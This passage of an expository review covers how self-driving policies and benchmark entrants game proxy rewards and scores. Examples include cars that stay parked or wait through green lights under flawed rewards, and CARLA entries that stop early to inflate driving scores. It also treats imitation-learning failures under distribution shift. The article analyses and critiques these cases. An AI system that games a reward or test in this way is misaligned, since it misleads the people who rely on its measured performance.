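Suppose r is 0.9, which would please most designers, and the new policy gains 3 standard deviations on the proxy. If it does this by spending all its time in a situation that made up one ten-thousandth of the original driving, χ² is 9,999. The right-hand side is then 2.7 − 0.436 × 99.995, or about −41. In the worst case, a policy that looks 3 standard deviations better could be about 41 standard deviations worse. A policy that stays close to the original driving has a much smaller χ², which is why some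 proposed remedies penalize departures from it.

Pan and colleagues had also measured correlations, using 30 simulated runs for each policy. Most were positive, even for proxies that led to reward hacking. The speed proxy on the ramp was the exception. Its correlation was negative, which seems to contradict Laidlaw and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two groups measured different driving. Laidlaw and colleagues used a model of human drivers, while Pan and colleagues used policies from the beginning of training and from the point where the proxy score peaked. A designer who reports a correlation therefore also needs to report whose driving it was measured on.

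The correlation between proxy and true rewards is still worth checking because a poor one is a good reason to reject the proxy, although a high one is only a weak reason to trust it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the most highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

### Standing still as the best answer

If a reward only deducts points for collisions, the highest possible score is zero. A parked car that nobody hits gets that score, the same as a car that drives perfectly and more than one that sometimes crashes.

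*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own reward design with fourteen others in the CARLA simulator. Two of the fourteen used only a collision penalty, each with a different learning algorithm. Their cars averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered about 5 and 15 metres per attempt, and never completed a trip. Another design, LORD, penalized undesirable situations without rewarding good driving, and its car averaged 0.17 km/h. A version of LORD with an added reward for speed averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 67 per cent of its trips without a collision, but the average impact speed rose from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h.

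The two versions of LORD are good evidence that the missing reward kept the car still. But a missing reward does not explain every slow car in the comparison, because one design rewarded progress and overtaking and its car still averaged only 1.25 km/h. Wasif and colleagues gave every design the same network and training settings, so some of the other designs may have failed to learn because those settings did not suit them.

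In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the reward from Roach, a popular CARLA system. This reward adds up points for the right speed, position and heading. In one set of runs, the car didn't drive at all on many routes, which lost it points for speed but kept those for position and heading. This is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would score much higher. Better training can in principle get a car out of a local optimum, but it can't help under a collision-only reward because staying parked is the best policy there.

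The Roach reward also had a loophole at traffic lights. A car waiting at a red light continuously earned points for having the correct speed, zero. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably so that the light would turn red before they reached it.

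### Do more capable policies game more?

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that simulated driving agents often exploit a flawed objective, but the findings of newer driving experiments conflict. Jaeger and colleagues changed the batch size, the number of simulated steps the algorithm uses for each policy update, for both the Roach reward and a simpler one of their own. The simpler reward is based on the share of the route completed. It is reduced while the car breaks minor rules, and a collision ends the run. The table gives the benchmark's driving score, which has a maximum of 100.

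| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| Simple, route completion | 21 | 38 |

The score under the simple reward rose from 31 to 64 when the researchers further increased the batch size and trained for 300 million steps instead of 10 million. The starting score differs from the table because they had changed some settings. The collapse under the Roach reward is the local optimum described above, and it is poor evidence of gaming because that policy had hardly learned to steer and was also earning less of its own reward than it could have.

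The improvement under the simple reward is more informative. Jaeger and colleagues designed this reward so that the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the driving score, which leaves little gap between the two for stronger optimization to exploit. The improvement is therefore evidence against the idea that more optimization always means more gaming. But the driving score is itself a proxy for good driving. For example, the researchers set only loose limits on comfort and acknowledge that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. A policy that gained points by giving a rough ride within those limits would count as a success.

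*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares driving planners before and after reinforcement learning, including versions of ReCogDrive with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training raised the benchmark score from 0.863 to 0.905 for the smaller version and from 0.869 to 0.903 for the larger. Two measures that the score ignores got worse, more so in the smaller version. Compliance with the correct driving direction for the lane, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.013 in the smaller version and 0.006 in the larger. Lane keeping fell by 0.058 and 0.025.

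The larger model lost less on these measures, the opposite of what happened on the ramp. It lost more on another measure, the largest gap between the planned path and the simulated car's actual path, which grew by 40 cm, compared with 32 cm for the smaller model. One pair of models is too few to establish how size affects these losses, especially as the larger one also gained slightly less on the score. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both the score and driving direction after training. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve, and it chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving.

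Zhu and colleagues also examined TOAD, which searches for the path with the highest predicted score without changing the network. More searching raised its top candidates' official scores but reduced their compliance with the correct direction. Of the recent results, this is the closest to what Pan and colleagues found.

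## What happens when a benchmark score or a reported statistic becomes the target?

A benchmark score can rise without better driving through training, through search, or through engineers' own choices, such as where the car stops or which roads it drives on. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy, where a statistical pattern tends to break down once a central bank uses it for control. Similarly, a high benchmark score may be a fair sign of good driving until a prize or a publication depends on it, and then teams have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it.

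### The best place to stop

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition run in the CARLA simulator. Version 2.0 tests each entry on secret routes that average about 10 km and contain many hazards, such as roadworks that force the car into the oncoming lane. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty that starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Two collisions with vehicles leave 36 per cent of the score, and ten leave 0.6 per cent.

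Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this formula means for a car that makes frequent mistakes. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction the car completes, and I the factor by which the penalty shrinks in an average kilometre. If infractions come at a steady rate, the score is about

DS(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL).

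The factor x grows as the car drives on, while I^(xL) shrinks. The slope of the curve is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I), which is zero at

x = −1 / (L ln I).

Each extra metre raises the score until this point, after which the added penalties outweigh the gain in route completion. The researchers estimated I at 0.43 for their own model, and the official routes average 10.295 km. That gives x = 0.115, so the car would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km. The table applies the formula to several stopping points.

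| Distance driven | Route completed | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 5% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.18 km | 11% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 km | 15% | 0.28 | 4.1 |
| 3 km | 29% | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 5 km | 49% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 km | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The best stopping distance, xL, equals −1/ln I, so it depends only on how badly the car drives, not on the length of the route.

The team did not know how many hazards the secret routes contained. Zimmerlin (2024) explains in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* that early results suggested fewer than on the practice routes, so the team chose to stop the car after 1.5 km. According to the formula, the extra distance barely lowers the score. The car used its speed sensor to track how far it had driven, set its target speed to zero at the chosen distance and waited 180 seconds for the simulator to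 end the run.

On the 20 long practice routes, the same model scored 5.10 when it stopped after about a kilometre and 0.96 when it kept driving. Stopping cut its average route completion from 69 to 11 per cent. The score of 0.96 is well above what the formula predicts for such long drives, probably because real infractions come in clusters and a few lucky routes raise the average. The team came second in one track of the 2024 CARLA challenge and first in the other.

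The network's engineers found the loophole with a little calculus and added a rule to exploit it. The network played no part in the discovery, because it had learned by imitation and never trained on the driving score. The result is still specification gaming, since the score rose fivefold while the car left nearly nine tenths of the route undriven. Zimmerlin and colleagues reported this openly and proposed a fix.

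### Did the other entrants stop early too?

Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none had completed more than 18.1 per cent of the official routes. The leading entry provides direct evidence. *CarLLaVA* (2024), which describes it, compares several stopping distances and reports that the choice had a big impact on the final score of 6.87 out of 100.

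For the others, the inference is weaker. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) describes the winner of the 2023 map track, which completed 5.3 per cent of the official routes but 39 per cent of the practice routes. Stopping deliberately could explain the difference, but the car also got stuck by accident. In harsh weather it sometimes mistook a green light for red and waited indefinitely.

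Getting stuck could even raise the score. In one of their experiments on the practice routes, a variant of the system completed only 8.6 per cent of the distance and scored 2.45, while the submitted version completed 39 per cent and scored 1.99. A team that kept whichever version scored higher would have chosen the car that got stuck sooner, without intending to game the benchmark.

The CARLA organisers have since confirmed that some entrants stopped their runs early on purpose. They wrote that participants had worked out over time that the best approach was to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route. They called this contrary to the spirit of the competition, because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. They named no teams, so how many did this on purpose is unknown.

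### Two ways to repair the score

Stopping early raises the score whenever −1/(L ln I) is less than 1, which on the official routes means an I below 0.907. A car whose only fault was hitting other vehicles would fall below that value at about two collisions per route, and Zimmerlin notes that every top entry was far below it.

The team's remedy is a normalised driving score, which calculates the penalty from infractions per kilometre instead of the total number. The score is then about 100 · x · I, which rises in a straight line as the car completes more of the route. In a separate test of the team's model, stopping early raised the old score from 0.70 to 4.81 but cut the normalised score from 5.02 to 0.98. (The researchers had also made each infraction more expensive, to keep the new scores in a familiar range.)

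*PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of biases in a driving planner, adopted the normalised score for CARLA's long practice routes but kept the official score for shorter ones. CARLA itself chose a different formula for version 2.1 of the competition, which began in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c · n),

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a weight, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.25 for running a stop sign. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous scenarios, uses the same formula, and *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) chose version 2.1 as the common test for its comparison.

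If infractions come at a steady rate, the new score always rises with distance, so stopping no longer helps, but the rise is small. If a car with an I of 0.43 got all its penalties from hitting vehicles, about 1.65 per kilometre, it would score 4.8 under version 2.1 after 1.18 km, 7.2 at the halfway point and 7.7 at the end. The second half of the route adds only half a point.

A car can score higher by stopping early if it would otherwise have a serious collision later. A car that has driven 90 per cent of a route without an infraction has a score of 90. If it continues and hits a pedestrian but completes the route, its score falls to 50. An entrant could exploit this only by predicting where its car will fail, which is difficult on secret routes but may be possible for a car that can estimate its own uncertainty.

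### Stop signs that did not count

A benchmark can also distort a system's design through what it omits. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, retrained Perception PlanT, a planner whose developers had worked with a benchmark that did not penalize running stop signs. The planner received the scene as a set of boxes around objects, with no boxes for stop signs. It had scored 58 on the original benchmark. On routes where stop signs counted, it ignored them all, committed 1.87 stop-sign infractions per kilometre and scored 37. Those routes were also in towns that the planner had not trained on, so the signs may not explain the whole drop.

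The developers built what their benchmark measured and weren't exploiting the score, so the missing stop signs were closer to a side effect than to gaming.

The same researchers submitted the published code of four leading systems to an older version of the CARLA Leaderboard. Interfuser's score fell from a reported 76 to 34, and TCP's fell from 70 to 48. Given these gaps, a reader could not safely credit a high score to the method in the accompanying paper. The gaps do not prove that anyone cheated, because released code can differ from the code that earned the original score.

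### Scoring a plan against a recording

The CARLA Leaderboard is a closed-loop test. Open-loop tests are faster and cheaper, and for years researchers relied on one that uses nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded in real cities. The planner sees a few moments of a drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Its score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

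In 2023 Zhai and colleagues tested AD-MLP, a small network that used no camera images. It received only the car's own recent motion and a simple command such as "turn left", yet it did about as well on this score as planners that processed the whole scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues, whose network used only speed and acceleration.

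This works because most driving continues the motion of the moment before. A car doing 36 km/h on a straight road will usually be about 10 metres further along a second later. The car's recent motion also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, a network can extend the braking and match the recording almost perfectly without detecting the pedestrian. That cue is missing when the network itself drives, because no human has begun to brake.

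Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. Zimmerlin and colleagues reported that AD-MLP had a driving score of 18.05 out of 100 and completed no route without an infraction. The next-lowest planner in their comparison scored 40.70, and their own scored 84.21. AD-MLP, like the other older planners, had been trained on driving in CARLA, so the switch from real streets to a simulator does not explain its poor result.

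Wang and colleagues compared the distance error with closed-loop driving scores for seven planners. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. Across all seven, the rank correlation was −0.36, so smaller errors went with slightly better driving. The researchers conclude that the error is an unreliable guide to driving performance. With only seven planners, though, chance could easily have produced a correlation of this size or hidden a stronger one.

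### A better open-loop score

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still uses recorded drives but no longer asks whether the planner copied the human. It simulates the planned path for four seconds while other road users move as they did in the recording. The score is

The benchmark score multiplies three terms: no collision at fault, staying on the road, and a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), comfort (weight 2) and progress (weight 5).

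Crashing or leaving the road can cancel the points earned for everything else. A network whose only input is the car's own motion scores 65.6 out of 100, compared with 83.4 for UniAD and 94.8 for human drivers.

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop score on Bench2Drive for eight planners with published results on both benchmarks. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for collision avoidance, partly because all eight planners scored within two and a half points of the maximum there.

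The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety figures of the eight planners but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues believe its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the Bench2Drive scoring they used for this comparison leaves slow driving out of the main score. Two of the planners that overtook SafeDrive in the ranking had also made less progress than it did on NAVSIM.

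A correlation of 0.90 is a good reason to prefer NAVSIM to the older distance error. But it comes from planners as their developers published them, and the traffic experiments showed that a correlation can fail once training strongly optimizes the proxy.

### Training directly on the benchmark

Developers now use the NAVSIM score as a training reward. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, followed a planner called AutoDrive-P³ through this kind of training. Progress was the easiest part of the score to improve, so the policy first learned to drive more aggressively. Collisions and departures from the road increased, and the total score fell below its starting point. Training began to repair the safety measures only after progress had levelled off. The drop in the total score was a training failure rather than gaming, because the policy was doing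 worse on its own objective.

The researchers accept the aggressive phase and then switch to a second reward. In this second phase, a path that fails the collision or road check gets no points. Any other path gets points for safety and for ending near where the human driver ended. This raised AutoDrive-P³'s score from 90.2 with its original training to 91.8, in half the training time.

That gain looks less impressive when the score is broken into its parts. Progress rose from 83.7 to 88.9, above the human drivers' 87.5, but scores fell for collisions (98.9 to 98.6), staying on the road (97.7 to 97.3) and time to collision (96.6 to 95.5). The new planner drives better only if five points of progress outweigh those losses, a judgment already built into the benchmark's weights. The same method had the opposite effect on a second planner, ReCogDrive, improving all three safety measures and slightly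 reducing progress.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* took more precautions. The researchers trained a planner on Waymo's rater feedback score, for which people grade up to three possible paths in each scene. A planned path scores higher when it runs closer to a graded path and when that path has a higher grade. Before training, the researchers looked for ways the planner could cheat the score. One way was to exploit the gap between the score's two checkpoints, so they added more checkpoints in between.

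The second loophole was that the score counts only the best match among the graded paths, so a policy can learn to aim for whichever highly graded path is easiest to imitate in the training scenes. For training, the researchers replaced the best match with a weighted average over all the graded paths. Each path's weight depends only on its grade, so the policy cannot change the weights by steering towards a particular path.

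Averaging how well a path matches several highly rated paths may favor one that leads into an obstacle. Suppose that raters give the same high grade to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. A path on the left matches one of these and gets about half the available points. A path between them leads into the obstacle, but it could score higher if it counts as more than half a match to each. Whether this ever happens depends on how quickly the score falls with distance from the rated paths.

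The researchers kept Waymo's unmodified score for testing. The planner's score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on 100 driving sequences it had not trained on. On the full set of 438, most of which it had trained on, the score rose more than twice as much, from 7.37 to 8.63. Curious-VLA, another planner they trained on rater scores, gained 1.33 on the full set but only 0.15 on the unseen sequences. Much of what these planners learned was therefore specific to the scenes they had trained on.

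The gain on unseen sequences is a real improvement by the raters' standard. But the test score still has both loopholes, so it cannot be used to tell whether closing them improved the driving between the checkpoints.

### Miles per disengagement

Companies have also had reason to manage a public statistic. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements, or handovers to the safety driver, so anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

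The ranking depends heavily on where the cars drive. In a hypothetical example, a system needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 500 miles in a dense city centre. If a company drives 5,000 miles in each, it can expect 10.5 disengagements, or about one per 950 miles. If it moves 4,000 of the city miles to the suburbs, it can expect 2.9, or about one per 3,450 miles. The same software now looks more than three times as good, and the company learns less about the streets where it needs takeovers most often.

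The disengagement count also depends on human judgement. A careful safety driver takes over early, often when the car would have handled the situation. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. Each disengagement counts once, whether the driver prevented a fatal crash or merely disliked the car's choice of lane. A robotaxi without a safety driver may stop in the road when its software can't handle a situation, a nuisance that a count of takeovers wasn't designed to measure.

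The California DMV announced the adoption of revised autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing that June called the rules the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. According to The Robot Report, the new reporting requirements focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and include more detail on collisions and data on miles travelled.

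Disengagements are not on that list. This suggests that the state has moved away from them as a measure of safety, but the old reporting duty may still apply.

The new measures are closer to what other road users experience. For example, a count of immobilised vehicles would include a robotaxi that blocks a street. But the measures also give companies new numbers to improve. A fleet can reduce hard braking by spotting hazards earlier, or by braking too gently when a child runs into the road. Regulators would need the collision reports to tell which had happened, and serious collisions are rare enough that this could take a long time.

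## Why does driving learned in simulation break when conditions change?

Even an accurate benchmark score measures driving only under the test conditions. When researchers change those conditions slightly, such as by moving an obstacle or sending the car to a new town, planners with good scores often turn out to have learned something much narrower than how to drive. Much of this problem, called distribution shift, comes from how people train planners, so more realistic graphics would not fix it.

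### Too little variety

The planner in *PlanT 2.0* receives the exact positions of vehicles, pedestrians, cones and signs as a list of boxes, plus a simple map, instead of camera images. The researchers could move or delete a single object and see how the planned path changed, without detection errors affecting the result. The planner learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the simulator's internal data and can handle every type of hazard in the CARLA Leaderboard 2.0. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite.

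The researchers took a scene in which roadworks block the car's lane and moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, then beside the road. In both cases, the planned path still swerved as if the roadworks were in the car's own lane. When the researchers put the roadworks back but removed the cones behind the warning sign, the planner did not react to the sign. Roadworks in the CARLA simulator always look much the same, so a planner can pass both training and testing with a fixed response to cones.

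Lane changes had a similar problem. From a moderate distance, the planner found a good path around the obstacle. When the researchers placed the car closer, it needed a steeper path, but the planner kept the usual slope, so its path ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so the recordings contained few examples of steeper ones.

The most dangerous shortcut relied on the direction the car was pointing. The researchers took four scenes where oncoming traffic kept the car from passing an obstacle, and rotated the car by hand. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though the oncoming cars were still there. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the recordings a car at that angle nearly always had a clear road ahead.

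The planner also did worse in a town missing from its training data. CARLA's long practice routes all run through one simulated town. When that town was left out of training, the planner's normalised score on these routes, which removes the reward for stopping early, fell from 28.6 to 13.4. PDM-Lite scored 61.6. The planner still completed 83 per cent of the distance, down from 91, so most of the loss came from extra infractions.

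Unfamiliar streets may not explain the whole drop. The excluded town had supplied almost 40 per cent of the training data, and the researchers replaced it with repeated data from other towns, which made the training less varied. They also warn that some of the planner's failures may be specific to CARLA or to PDM-Lite. Real roadworks vary more, so a planner trained on real streets would probably not depend on cones in this way. It could still learn a similar shortcut from anything that looks the same throughout its data.

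### Small errors that grow

An imitator's errors tend to lead to more errors, because they take the car into situations that the recordings hardly contain. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the policy's error rate in situations that the expert got into. If a bad step costs at most 1, the policy's expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to

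T² × ε.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and drives for a minute, so T is 600, and it makes one error in 10,000 decisions. If the car recovered immediately from every error, the expected number of steps in error would be 600 × 0.0001, or 0.06. The bound is 600² × 0.0001, or 36. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure to 0.12 but quadruples the second to 144.

The bound contains T twice because a longer drive offers more chances to make an error and leaves more steps for that error to spoil. In the worst case, all the risk of error falls on the first decision. The car then has a 6 per cent chance of spoiling all 600 steps, an average of 36 spoiled steps per drive. If the risk is spread evenly, a typical error spoils only half the drive, and the average falls to about 18.

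Mistakes are usually easier to recover from in real driving, because a car that drifts 20 cm from the lane centre can steer back. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that if a wrong action adds a penalty of at most u steps when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the total extra penalty is at most u × T × ε. In the example, that is only 0.3 steps if u is 5. But for this bound, ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, and ordinary imitation does not measure or reduce that rate.

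DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) starts by training a policy on recorded expert driving. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Researchers add these corrections to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

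Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game where the track floats in space and a kart can fall off. Training on more of a human player's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all similar and contained hardly any recoveries. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on recordings of an expert, a planning program, often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

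DAgger is awkward to use with a real car because someone has to let a half-trained policy drive into dangerous situations. In a simulator, nobody gets hurt, and a program can supply the corrections. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) still builds on the method to train policies that drive from simulated images. As a simpler substitute, the PlanT 2.0 team shifted and rotated the car slightly in the recorded data so that the planner would learn to return to its path.

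*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that neither frequent replanning nor a shorter planning horizon necessarily closes the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. Replanning more often gives the car less time to follow a bad plan, but a new plan is of little use if the policy has never learned what to do from the car's new position.

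### Effects mistaken for causes

More information can make a policy trained to imitate human drivers perform worse. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of the human driver, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy can match the driver by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian ahead. When the policy drives, the light stays off because nobody has pressed the brake, so the car does not stop. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to respond to the pedestrian instead.

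The dashboard example is an illustration, but the paper also cites an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two policies with the same network design, one of which also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted recorded driving better but drove worse.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
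| Average distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied so much that their ranges overlap, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion. The result is also consistent with that of AD-MLP, the network without a camera that matched recordings well but failed in closed-loop tests.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Felipe Codevilla and colleagues, describes cars that stop and never start again, which it calls the inertia problem. A car that waits at a red light for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second, stays still for 299 decisions and starts on the 300th. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore be right almost every time by staying stopped whenever the speed is zero. A car that follows this rule will stay stopped, whatever made it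 stop. In one set of tests, the problem got worse with more training data, which makes sense if the extra data contained the same long waits.

A car trained by imitation that stays stopped when it should go has learned a rule that stops working when the car controls its own speed. Its behavior looks similar to that of the cars that gamed the Roach reward by sitting through green lights, but it gets no reward for waiting.

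PlanT 2.0 avoids the inertia problem by leaving the car's speed out of the planner's input, after including it made the driving worse in early tests. But a planner needs an estimate of speed to brake properly, and this one seems to infer it from the speed limit. When the researchers raised the limit in a scene with a pedestrian crossing, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They warn that a car already moving slowly might stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the braking pattern the planner learned.

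A better test of what causes an action is to change one thing and see whether the expert acts differently. If someone switches the dashboard light on by hand, a human driver will keep driving. de Haan and colleagues trained one network on many different combinations of inputs, then used trial runs or questions to an expert to find the combination that worked. The method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, but they tested it in simple games and control tasks, where there are far fewer possible causes than on a street.

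Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem or another result of the policy's errors affecting what it encounters next. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes the dispute and concludes that the problem is unsolved either way. Each case has so far needed its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of asking the expert again, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

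### A teacher that sees too much

PDM-Lite reads the positions of all nearby road users from the simulator, including pedestrians hidden behind parked cars. Its original version slowed down early for these hidden pedestrians. A camera-based policy trained on recordings of its driving was therefore trained to brake when the images showed only an ordinary street with parked cars.

Zimmerlin and colleagues changed a few of PDM-Lite's settings so that it braked later and harder, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then clearly visible. Policies trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often. PDM-Lite's own rate of hitting pedestrians did not change, so measuring its safety alone would not have shown how much better its recordings had become for training.

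A careful driver on a real street slows down before someone steps out, so this is not an argument for braking late there. The original recordings showed this early slowing, but the policy couldn't reliably connect it with anything in the images. Human drivers are a less extreme case than PDM-Lite because, like the cameras, they can't see through parked cars, though they may notice things the cameras miss.

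The mismatch remained at night. In one failure, the pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached them, a few frames before the collision. PDM-Lite, the teacher, had more information than the policy and would already have braked by then. Its recordings therefore contained no example of a car still moving at speed with a pedestrian that close, so the policy had not learned an emergency stop. DAgger is meant to cover unfamiliar situations like this one.

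PDM-Lite also uses information about roadside fences and leaves less room for oncoming traffic on roads that have them. PlanT 2.0's planner received no information about fences and repeatedly hit them. It also scraped obstacles that PDM-Lite passed cleanly, because PDM-Lite steers so close to them that a small error in copying its path is enough to cause contact. The planner might have been safer if it had learned from a less efficient teacher that kept a wider gap.

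Developers still use teachers with perfect information because such teachers are quick to train. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, trained a policy that receives exact positions, then trained a camera-only planner to copy it. The teacher scored 95.8 on NAVSIM and the planner scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers. The drop is small, but NAVSIM's four-second drives leave little time for copying errors to build up.

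### Different sensors, vehicles and drivers

The mechanisms described so far can cause problems even within a single simulator. Real streets also differ from any simulation in what the sensors register, how the car responds to its controls and how other people drive. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of these differences in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator is too easy and hides a real failure, from false alarms, when engineers spend time on a failure that only happens in the simulator.

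A planner may depend on one sensor more than its designers expect. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained a system that learned to pull into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks and then move back. It planned the return correctly while the cones were in the camera image. Once the cones left the image, it planned to stay in the wrong lane, even though the lidar could still detect them. The car often hit oncoming traffic as a result. A camera with a narrower view could presumably cause the same failure earlier.

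Small differences in how a car handles can be just as damaging. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive many cars in the same simulated traffic and learn from the results. When they moved early versions to the CARLA simulator, where cars respond less directly to the controls, the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The researchers then randomly varied each training car's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent and hid this variation from the policy. They describe this change as crucial for getting the policies to drive in CARLA at all.

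Other drivers are harder to simulate than steering. The benchmark nuPlan uses scenes from real streets, in which the surrounding vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple model that reacts to the test car. *DriveZero* lists scores for a test car that exactly repeats the human driver's movements. On one standard set of scenes, that car scores 93.5 with recorded traffic and 80.3 with reacting traffic. Its path is the same in both cases and cannot adapt to the new traffic, so the 13-point difference comes from how the benchmark simulates the other vehicles.

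In self-play, the policy trains in traffic that reacts to it, but the other drivers are copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which one car approached on a main road and the other from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other without relying on the rule, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

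Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits "alien driving conventions". They added 30 minutes of human driving to the training, about 1/2,500 of what comparable imitation methods use, and report that the resulting policies coordinate with recorded human traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards a policy for moving as a model of human traffic would. Both approaches reintroduce some imitation, mainly to teach the policy what other people expect.

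### A policy that learned only from itself

The most successful self-play experiment is good evidence that a driver trained in simulation need not be brittle. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 1.6 billion km of traffic, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

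This kind of training avoids several of the problems above because the policy has no teacher with extra information and practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. To make training more varied, the researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored the eight training maps, added noise to the policy's observations, and varied vehicle sizes. They also gave each simulated driver its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic.

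The finished policy then drove in three outside benchmarks without further training and beat the best specialised system on each. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers blamed nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two on other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

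None of this took place on real roads, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so it did not have to interpret camera images. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from real streets and include some of the errors that real sensors make, but each lasts only 8 to 14 seconds, and a computer model controls the other vehicles. The CARLA result is weaker evidence of adaptation because the training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own.

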